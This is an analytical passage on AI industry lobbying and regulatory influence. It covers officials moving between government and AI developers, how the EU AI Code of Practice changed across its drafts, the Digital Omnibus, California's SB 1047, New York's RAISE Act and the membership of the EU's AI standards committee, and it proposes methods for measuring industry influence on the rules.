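The share of US federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles rose from 11 percent in 2022 to 26 percent, or 3,570 people, in 2025, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Some of the growth is relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a lobbying group whose partners include OpenAI and Apple, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who used to lobby on technology policy has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington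 Among Big Firms and Upstarts*).

It is unclear how many of the 3,570 used to work in government. The nearest figure comes from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. It found in 2025 that 53 percent of lobbyists for the electric manufacturing and equipment sector, which includes Microsoft and Oracle, had also worked in government. Technology companies seem to be following a long-standing hiring practice in Washington lobbying. Former federal employees already made up about 42 percent of the lobbyists at outside firms in the data from 1998 to 2008, and brought in 56 percent of the revenue. The registers are also incomplete, because US law requires registration only from people who spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying. A former official who advises a developer on whom to call need not register.

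### From government to the developers, and back

The most detailed list of individual moves is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). It names over 100 senior officials from the Biden administration who have gone to the AI industry, defined broadly to include chip makers, investors and consultants. The Project is an advocacy group that wants to keep people with industry ties out of a future Democratic administration. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 former officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at the defence software company Palantir. This second publication includes no replies from the companies.

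The jobs these people do matter more than the totals. Katrina Mulligan, a former Defense Department official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Both jobs are closer to sales than to regulation. Others had worked on subjects nearer to AI policy, such as Tarun Chhabra, who went from the National Security Council to Anthropic, and Benjamin Schwartz, who led the national security division of the office that subsidised chip factories and is now at OpenAI. The list also doesn't show how many Biden officials went to banks, defence contractors or universities, so it can't establish whether AI companies hired an unusual share. The Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out officials who meant to stay.

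Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The same year, Rishi Sunak, who had created the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give the fees to charity, and the UK's watchdog on such appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company. In both cases, a developer hired someone who had helped build a body that tests its models. There is no evidence that either person had been lenient with the developer beforehand.

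State politics also matters, since states have passed most of the binding US rules on advanced AI. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom of California, became OpenAI's vice president of global policy, according to her old law firm's announcement, Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*. She had left the governor's office well before he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so she cannot have used her position there to secure the veto in the hope of a job. If the Senate results carry over to governors, her link to Newsom would lose much of its value when he leaves office in January 2027, though her knowledge of how California makes policy would still be valuable.

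Hiring former officials also draws political attacks. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, had worked in the Biden Justice Department and for Senate Democrats, and another of its lobbyists, Mary Croghan, had been a senior Republican staff member on the judiciary committee. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of using liberal staff to push the previous administration's agenda. Anthropic did not comment to the newspaper, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Sacks in a post about the company's cooperation with the administration. Sacks had himself come to the White House from venture capital. He treated Anthropic's support for regulation as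 the sign of capture, whereas most critics of the industry look for capture in lobbying against regulation.

Movement into government is harder to count. The Washington Examiner's *The lobbying swamp is alive and well in Trump’s second term* reports that the first Trump administration had hired nearly 300 lobbyists by its midpoint and that the number hired by the second is unknown. A White House spokesman said the only special interest guiding the administration's decisions was that of the American people.

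The government institutes that test AI models recruited people who had worked at AI companies. In 2024 the US institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research on alignment (making models do what people intend) at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became its chief technology officer. Very few people outside the companies had tested a frontier model, so a rule against hiring company staff would have left the institutes with little expertise.

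These researchers might bring their old employer's assumptions with them, such as which dangers are worth testing for. They might also know where the company cuts corners. In the only relevant data, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in toughness between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. The sample was small (195 lawyer-case pairs), and prosecuting a company over its accounts is very different from designing a test for dangerous capabilities. Neither institute writes binding rules, but regulators without their own laboratories may adopt the tests the institutes design.

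### Two European disputes

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He then became an adviser to Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that develops AI models, and held shares in it. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Their position was close to what Mistral wanted, and critics believed O had influenced it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied publicly that the company did not oppose regulation, but thought that safety law should apply to products rather than to the underlying models.

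The case is weak evidence of influence, even though a former minister had a financial stake and the government changed its position at a decisive time. The French government had wanted a national AI champion for years, and O had held that view in office, so he may have been telling his former colleagues what they already believed. Germany and Italy took the same position without a former minister at Mistral. The final Act also kept binding duties for general-purpose models, though it exempted open-source models from some of them, which helped Mistral.

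A more recent dispute concerns Aura Salla, who was Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023 and later became a member of the European Parliament. In February 2026 the Parliament's industry committee made her its lead negotiator on the part of the Digital Omnibus that would change EU data protection law. In a letter, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), seven watchdog groups asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. They wrote that Salla had lobbied for Meta on EU privacy rules, had met her former employer several times, including in September 2024 and January 2025, and had not listed her Meta job as a potential conflict of interest when she took the role.

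The failure to declare is the most serious point because, if the letter is right, it broke the Parliament's code of conduct. The meetings are weaker evidence because Meta has met many members of the Parliament. Salla had left Meta almost three years before the committee chose her, and voters had elected her with that job on her record. The letter came before she had drafted anything, so it concerns only the risk that she would favour Meta. Anyone can now look for signs of this by comparing her amendments with Meta's published requests and with the amendments of party colleagues who never worked for a technology company.

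### Fellows paid by philanthropies

Critics of AI safety advocates make a similar complaint about them. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. The critics argued that the fellows would steer these offices towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that the policies the foundation favoured, such as licences for powerful models, would benefit the leading developers. One of those developers, OpenAI, had received $30 million from the foundation in 2017.

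Horizon says it is nonpartisan and does not direct its fellows' policy views. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar arrangement since 1973, placing scientists in Congress. In 2023 its programme took money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia for a group of AI fellows, although the association selects the fellows itself.

Unlike a company, the philanthropies do not profit from weak rules, but fellows can shape a bill in the same way whoever pays them. A congressional office with only one person who understands AI will rely heavily on that person. Wagner warns about this kind of dependence, but whether it has given fellows control over any bill is unknown. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably already interested in AI risk, so simply comparing their bills with those of other offices would exaggerate the fellows' effect.

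### How to test the effect on AI rules

No study yet appears to link the careers of people who work on AI policy to the content of AI rules. Methods for this exist, and most of the difficulty is in the data.

The patent study is the best model. A researcher would list the requests that developers made about each draft rule, record which ones officials accepted, and identify the officials responsible for each provision. If an official accepted more requests from a company that later hired her than from other companies, and also favoured similar companies that might have hired her, the most likely explanation would be leniency towards potential employers. Comparing how the same official treated different companies would control for officials who are generous to all of them. The data on requests would come from dockets, and the data on careers from professional biographies and ethics filings.

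Agencies seldom say who drafted what, though. The Federal Register names a contact for each proposed rule and NIST often credits authors, but most other drafting is anonymous. Agencies also assign provisions by expertise, whereas examiners receive applications at random. An agency will give the section on model testing to the former OpenAI researcher because she knows the subject, and OpenAI's requests on that section may be better informed because the company knows it too.

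The small number of requests is a further obstacle. If officials accept 30 percent of requests from ordinary companies, an effect as large as the highest estimate for patents would raise the rate for a future employer to about 35 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, a researcher would need roughly 1,400 requests from future employers and as many from other companies. AI rules have produced far fewer. A study limited to AI could therefore detect only a very large effect, and a null result would be weak evidence that no effect exists. Pooling AI with other technical fields would help, but it requires assuming that AI officials behave like officials in those fields.

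Researchers could also study what happens when officials leave office, as they have with lobbyists connected to departing senators. If such connections help, a developer that employs a former staff member of a commissioner or agency head should succeed less often after that official leaves, compared with developers whose contacts stayed. Logeart applied the same idea to meetings around the 2019 change of Commission. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025), a study of Japan, uses similar before-and-after comparisons to test for gains in government loans, contracts and share prices at companies that hire former civil servants. This method would be easier to apply to AI developers' federal contracts than to the rules they follow, because every contract has a date and a price.

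## Comparisons of drafts with what companies asked for

Meeting logs and career records show who was in a position to influence a rule, but finding out whether the rule changed requires reading its drafts. Several AI rules have published drafts, which campaigners and journalists have compared with companies' requests. This is a manual form of preference attainment, so it measures whether companies got what they asked for, not whether they caused the result. It is most informative when the drafters explain their changes, as they did for the EU's Code of Practice.

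### Two channels into the Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code supplies details that the Act leaves out, such as the deadline in days for reporting an incident.

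The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these rules, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. It chose them partly for their lack of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024. This open channel let them comment in working groups and in writing. The initial consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336.

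The chairs also held workshops for model providers only. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl that appeared between the third draft and the final text, found that 15 of the invited firms, nearly half, were US companies. Other participants joined online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the top ten. Insiders said the other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

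Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. That was true of the plenary, but the developers also had their own workshops. A Commission spokesman told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that the process had favoured nobody and that everyone could take part through "the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own page, which describes the provider workshops as additional to the plenary. A better defence, also on that page, is that providers are the main addressees of the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

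In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) make the most serious allegation about the process, that in its last weeks the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may well have known, but the article gives no source or document. If the claim is right, these companies could object to wording that nobody else had seen. Measuring the effect would require comparing the version they saw with the published one.

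The US government also objected to the Code in a letter from its Mission to the EU, which the Commission confirmed had been sent. Bloomberg reported that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and urged a pause in implementing the AI Act. These demands were general, and no public evidence shows that Washington asked for changes to the three safety provisions traced below. The letter became public in late April 2025, too late to have shaped the third draft, though the Trump administration had been threatening tariffs over EU digital rules since February.

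### Three provisions through four texts

The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, followed in July 2025, with a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

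| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, no exemptions listed | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | For every identified systemic risk, with exemptions | Same duty, with exemptions |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers must treat it as a systemic risk | Providers must treat it as a systemic risk | Optional | Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, then decide |
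| Keeping records of serious incidents | No set period | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

The providers' position gained ground in some rows and lost it in others. The reasons for each change matter more than the tally.

### Outside testing

Under the first draft, companies that signed the Code would commit to enough independent expert testing before release, by the AI Office or outside evaluators. But the drafters also asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary, so the commitment was less firm than it looks in the table.

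Providers objected that the field of outside evaluators was too young for a strict mandate, that testing could be onerous, and that it might become a system of prior approval. Other respondents wanted mandatory testing. The second draft narrowed the duty and let a provider rely on internal tests if it had searched in good faith for a qualified evaluator and found none. In a box beside the text, the drafters named the providers' concerns and said the revision addressed them. They added that providers were free to disagree with an evaluator's recommendations.

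This evidence is unusually direct because the drafters identified both the group that objected and the change they made in response. But they had already thought of one of the objections, since they asked in the first draft how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". They may have known this from their own work, or heard it from providers at the first workshop on 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared. The first draft lists that workshop among its sources, so comparing it with later drafts would miss anything the companies won in October.

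The third draft moved the other way, requiring outside evaluation of every systemic risk the provider had identified unless the model was a safe derivative of another model or "similarly safe" to one already on the market. To count as similarly safe, a model had to add no new abilities and score no higher than the comparison model on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a flagship model that beat its predecessor on those tests did not qualify. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged the third draft considerably weaker than the first overall but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies still saw "serious issues", including burdensome external risk assessments.

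Providers did obtain softer terms in the same draft. They got until November 2025 to find evaluators and could reject any who would not protect trade secrets. The drafters also clarified that the AI Office need not be one of the evaluators. Ordinary API access would be enough for research after release.

The final text kept the duty and its main exemptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes it as requiring qualified independent evaluators unless the provider has shown that the model is comparably safe or has been unable to secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Providers who wanted voluntary testing therefore did not get it. The exemption for failed searches could still matter a great deal, because a provider that finds nobody suitable may release the model anyway.

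### Which risks count

The list of systemic risks determines what a provider has to test for. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft merged automated research into loss of control and kept discrimination.

Google and Microsoft then argued, in confidential papers to member states, that discrimination should become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained the papers and found that both had made the point in identical words. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with risks to privacy, free expression and democratic processes. Civil society groups protested to the Commission, and eight current and former MEPs expressed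 "great concern".

The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated or worked from the same text, but not that the papers caused the change. The drafters said that other parts of the AI Act, and laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, deal better with some of the risks they had dropped. The argument has some force, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler program can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, so the drafters could lawfully have kept discrimination on the list, and they chose the option the two companies wanted.

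The first draft already separated mandatory from optional risks, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split to the second. The first draft named six risks and said only that providers "may" identify others, such as large-scale privacy violations. The second draft was firmer, requiring signatories to commit to considering a list of additional risks that included privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material. The third draft therefore looks like a larger retreat on these risks when compared with the second draft than with the first.

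The final text partly reversed the earlier weakening. It names four risks that every provider must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also list other risks that could stem from the model and decide which of them are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the types of risk they must draw on for this list include risks to fundamental rights and to society. A provider now has to consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk, though it could still conclude that it is not. The campaigners' report came out before this change.

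### What providers must report

Reporting duties also changed in both directions. The first draft required a provider to send the AI Office its safety report on a new model before release. Providers worried that this implied official approval, so the drafters made the report due at release in the second draft, and they gave this reason in the text, as they had with outside testing. The final Code kept that deadline but gives the AI Office an earlier look at a company's general safety framework, which the company must finalise at least two weeks before release and share unredacted within five business days of finalising it.

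The publication requirement also changed in providers' favor. Under the second draft, companies had to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The drafters said they wanted to match the AI Act more closely, although they acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. A company that stopped publishing could argue that it was still following the Code.

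The rules on reporting incidents became stricter. The second draft let companies concentrate on the serious incidents that were easier to identify, and its examples left out violations of fundamental rights. After objections, the third draft dropped that passage and set deadlines adapted from another part of the AI Act. It gave companies 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity incident, 10 for grave physical harm and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The final Code kept all four deadlines.

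The drafters reported broad agreement that incident reporting mattered, so stricter deadlines are not a defeat for the industry in the way mandatory outside testing is. The longer retention period probably went against some providers' wishes, but the drafters attributed the request only to "stakeholders". The second draft often attributes objections to providers, but the third seldom identifies anyone, so readers who want to score the later changes as wins or losses for the industry have to guess who asked for them.

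### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Because the Code is voluntary, companies could refuse to sign it, a bargaining tool that most lobbyists lack. Without the leading developers' signatures, the Code would have been close to useless. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argued that some in the EU had come to treat signatures as the measure of the Code's success. Drafters who feared a refusal could have softened a provision without anyone asking them to.

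Meta made the threat openly in February 2025, months before the text was final, when it said it would not sign the Code. Accounts differ on whether it left room for a deal. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, confirmed the refusal in July, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

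The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and will have to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties, so safety was not the main obstacle, at least for xAI. This fits what a source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

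Providers won several concessions on copyright in the third draft. For example, a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information. But not every late change favoured them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the third draft exempted open-source developers from a duty to prohibit copyright infringement by users, while the final text requires them to warn users about it.

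These mixed results fit two accounts of the Code. Providers may have pushed hard and won about half of what they wanted. Or they may have asked for more than they expected to get, so the apparent compromise could be close to their real goal. The 28 full signatures suggest that most providers found the Code acceptable, but companies might also have signed a strict Code if following it were easier than proving compliance on their own.

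### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before many of the AI Act's rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the Act. No series of drafts had been published, so Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposal with lobbying papers. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) covers eight changes. The Good Lobby (2026), which also campaigns on lobbying, counted seven that closely match the positions of large technology companies or their associations. *Article by article* attributes the eighth, on automated decisions about people, mainly to the insurance industry.

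Three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on this part of the package that differs from the proposal.

| Commission's proposal | Industry's request | Deal of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that judge their own system not to be high-risk need not register it | Dot Europe: the same; DigitalEurope: abolish mandatory registration | Registration restored |
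| Delay the rules on high-risk systems, by up to 16 months for many of them | CCIA and DigitalEurope: wait until 12 months after standards or guidance; Meta: pause the whole Act | Delay kept, with fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Allow the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems, not only high-risk ones | Google and the trade association ITI: extend to all systems and general-purpose models | Extended, but only where strictly necessary |

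Dot Europe, DigitalEurope and CCIA are trade associations whose members include the largest technology companies. On registration, the Commission's proposal closely matches Dot Europe's request. The AI Act lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but requires it to register that decision in a public database. Dot Europe asked the Commission to remove the registration duty, and the Commission proposed doing so. Legislators put the duty back in the deal, so if Dot Europe did influence the proposal, that influence was limited. The separate proposal on data protection, which contains the other five changes, has moved more slowly.

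The match on sensitive data is harder to check from the comparison, because the passage it quotes as the Commission's new text covers only high-risk systems. The extension to other systems is in a later paragraph, which the campaigners do not quote.

The delay has several other plausible causes. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would need to comply, and several governments supported more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the US government also wanted a pause. Because so many parties asked for a delay, a matching quotation from CCIA or Meta is weak evidence of whose request had an effect.

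### Seven out of eight compared with what

The strength of seven matches out of eight as evidence depends on how often a proposal would match an industry request by chance. The Commission had announced that it wanted to simplify digital law, which almost always means removing duties, and technology companies had filed long papers asking it to do that. If any given change had an 80 percent chance of matching a quotation from those papers, even if nobody in the Commission had read them, the probability of seven or more matches would be about 50 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, the probability would be 3.5 percent. Nobody has measured this chance, so the count could be strong evidence or almost no evidence.

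The comparison also starts from the changes the Commission proposed and looks for requests that resemble them, so it leaves out requests that failed. It lists Meta's request to pause the whole Act as a match for the delay, though the Commission proposed delaying only part of the Act. Logeart started from the requests instead and found that most organisations' comments failed.

The campaigners who chose the matches want stricter rules for technology companies, and they knew which company had made each request. They have published their quotations, often with links to the full papers, so anyone can check the wording, but it is much harder to check what they passed over. If an industry association searched in a similar way for consumer groups' requests that the Commission had adopted, it might also find a fair number.

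They credited the change on automated decisions to insurers when they could have attributed all eight changes to the technology industry, which counts in their favour. This choice also shows that they made judgements about causes. They applied no fixed rule for what counts as a match, or at least published none.

### Anthropic and SB 1047

California's SB 1047 offers better evidence of influence, because a company made its requests public and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had acted on them. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to do so.

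In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it could not support the bill as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support. It mainly asked the state to punish companies for the harm they caused instead of policing their safety practices in advance. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill.

| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
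| Limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | No civil penalties without harm or an imminent threat, though the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene |
| Drop the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Dropped, with some of its tasks moved to an existing agency |
| Judge developers by whether they took "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" replaced the stricter "reasonable assurance" |
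| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Kept |

Wiener said that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for, but met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Such acknowledgements are rare in cases of lobbying. This one goes much of the way to meeting Carpenter and Moss's third requirement for capture, that the industry acted on purpose and plausibly caused the shift. Whether the shift went against the public interest is a separate question. Anthropic argued that rigid rules written in advance would soon be out of date and could make models less safe. Supporters of the original bill thought that waiting for a catastrophe before imposing penalties defeated the bill's purpose.

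Besides Anthropic, investors, universities, several members of Congress and other developers had attacked the bill. Some of the amendments, such as the removal of criminal penalties for false statements, answered complaints that came mostly from these other critics. The committee that made the changes exists to control public spending, so it might have cut the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, to save money even without a letter from Anthropic.

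After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. A score based on the text would show a partial success for Anthropic, but it would not reflect that OpenAI got the outcome it wanted even though the amendments had not satisfied it.

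### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed most after New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Governor Kathy Hochul did so in December 2025. According to press reports, her office first proposed replacing most of the text with the wording of SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California had passed in September after SB 1047 failed.

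The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed the bill that month. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The compromise dropped that ban and relied on published safety frameworks and incident reports, as California's law does. It cut maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The compromise also added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

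Technology companies and their trade associations had lobbied against the original bill, and a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. The timing makes industry pressure a likely cause of the changes. But days earlier, President Trump had signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of funds over their AI laws, which gave Hochul a reason to stay close to California's existing law. Text-reuse software would trace much of the new wording to California's statute and none of it to a company, even if companies had suggested copying the statute.

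The negotiation over the RAISE Act left almost no record of what companies requested. The governor's office and the sponsors negotiated the changes, so an outsider can compare the June text with the final one but cannot compare either with what each company asked the governor to do. By contrast, hundreds of organisations put their views in writing during the Code's open rounds, and Anthropic published its letter on SB 1047.

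### A blind comparison

A better study would remove the choices that let a researcher find the answer she expects. She would start with a random sample of all the submissions on a draft, split each one into single demands, and remove the names. Two coders would then read each demand beside the draft and final versions of the provision it concerned, in random order and without knowing which was the draft, and say which version was closer to the demand.

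This gives the baseline that the Omnibus comparison lacks. If the text did not move towards a group's demands, coders should pick the final version about half the time. If they pick it 65 percent of the time for providers and 50 percent for civil society groups, the text moved towards the providers' demands. Detecting a gap of that size with 80 percent probability would take roughly 170 demands from each group, and more if many of them concern the same few provisions. The 336 submissions on the Code's second draft probably contain enough.

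The researcher would also pre-register the study by publishing the list of provisions, the coding rules and the planned analysis before seeing the final text. She could not then drop discrimination or outside testing from the list because of the results. It is too late to do this for the first edition of the Code, but the drafters recommended a review every two years. To study the next review this way, researchers would need the submissions labelled by type of organisation, and the Commission would have to decide in advance to release them.

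Blind coding would not separate a company's influence from other causes, but some comparisons within the data would help. The US government shared some of the providers' demands, such as less paperwork, and took no position on others, such as the terms on which evaluators handle trade secrets. If trade pressure drove the changes, the shared demands should have succeeded more often. Researchers could also compare points that providers raised in their workshops with points they made only in writing, but they would need the minutes, which other participants say they never received.

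## Membership counts of the committees that write AI standards

The drafters of the Code of Practice published three drafts, which let outsiders compare each one with what companies had asked for. The committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act keeps its working papers confidential, so campaigners who suspect that industry steers it have counted its members instead. In July 2025 they took their concerns to the European Ombudsman.

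### From a legal duty to a test

The Code covers general-purpose models, while the committee's standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The Act states the duties for these systems broadly. For example, they must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which does not tell an engineer what to measure. A harmonised standard could specify which error rate to calculate, on which groups of applicants, and what records to keep. The Commission's checklist for finished standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

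A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This presumption of conformity applies only to the duties that the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in her 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that in practice the standard can be the only way. The people who choose the error rate therefore decide much of what the law requires.

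The EU has divided the work between legislators and standards bodies this way since 1985, mostly for matters such as machine safety or chemicals in toys. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. Engineers can calculate what load a crane will bear, but they have no special authority to decide how much more often a hiring system may reject women than men.

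In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), created in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through a national body and work in small groups. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry. The national bodies then vote on the text, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

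### The 143 members

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members of JTC 21 and sorted them by employer.

| Affiliation | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|
| Companies (54 people) | 38% |
| Consultancies (24 people) | 17% |
| Academia | 16% |
| Civil society | 9% |
| Others | about 20% |

The 55 percent quoted in headlines is the combined share of companies and consultancies. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

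The campaigners had no official list of employers to work from, and their own list was incomplete. CEN and CENELEC keep a membership list on an internal platform, but it shows only each expert's name, contact details and national body. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total was 200, the campaigners' list was missing 57 experts, and the corporate share could have been anywhere from 39 percent, if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, to 68 percent, if they all did.

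The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the missing experts may differ from the ones the campaigners found. Members whose employers advertise their work are easier to find than civil servants who never mention theirs, which would inflate the corporate share. An Oracle executive, for example, had announced on LinkedIn that the company was "proud to be at the forefront" of AI standardisation.

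The Commission has also given two different accounts of who participates. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. In February 2026 it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025.

Both counts could be right about the same people. If the questionnaire treated consultants as independents, 62 percent of the 143 members the campaigners counted would fall outside industry. The European Commission did not report a definition of "independent" or the number of people who answered, and the results are on the internal platform. Whether consultants are independent depends on their clients, which JTC 21 doesn't make public.

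"Corporate" is a loose category too, because small firms and the largest developers often want different things. A €200,000 test is a minor expense for Google but could keep a start-up off the market. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other business associations co-signed, calls for stronger representation of small firms in standard-setting. If more small firms joined JTC 21, the corporate share in a count like this one would rise even as the largest companies' share fell.

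### What an affiliation predicts

National bodies cast the final vote on a standard, so Microsoft's four experts give it no votes at that stage, and it would have to persuade the committees that settle each country's position. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these committees and found that corporate interests supplied 56 percent of the experts in France, 50 percent in Britain and 58 percent in the Netherlands. These shares are close to the one for JTC 21, so counting experts at the national level does not weaken the campaigners' case much. But the figures don't show how any country voted, or whether its company experts agreed with one another.

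Membership counts are an even poorer guide to who wrote the text, because they treat a silent attendee the same as someone who drafted a clause. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, whereas ECOS, an environmental coalition, seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. Small Business Standards (SBS) chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which probably gives it more control over the text than several ordinary seats would.

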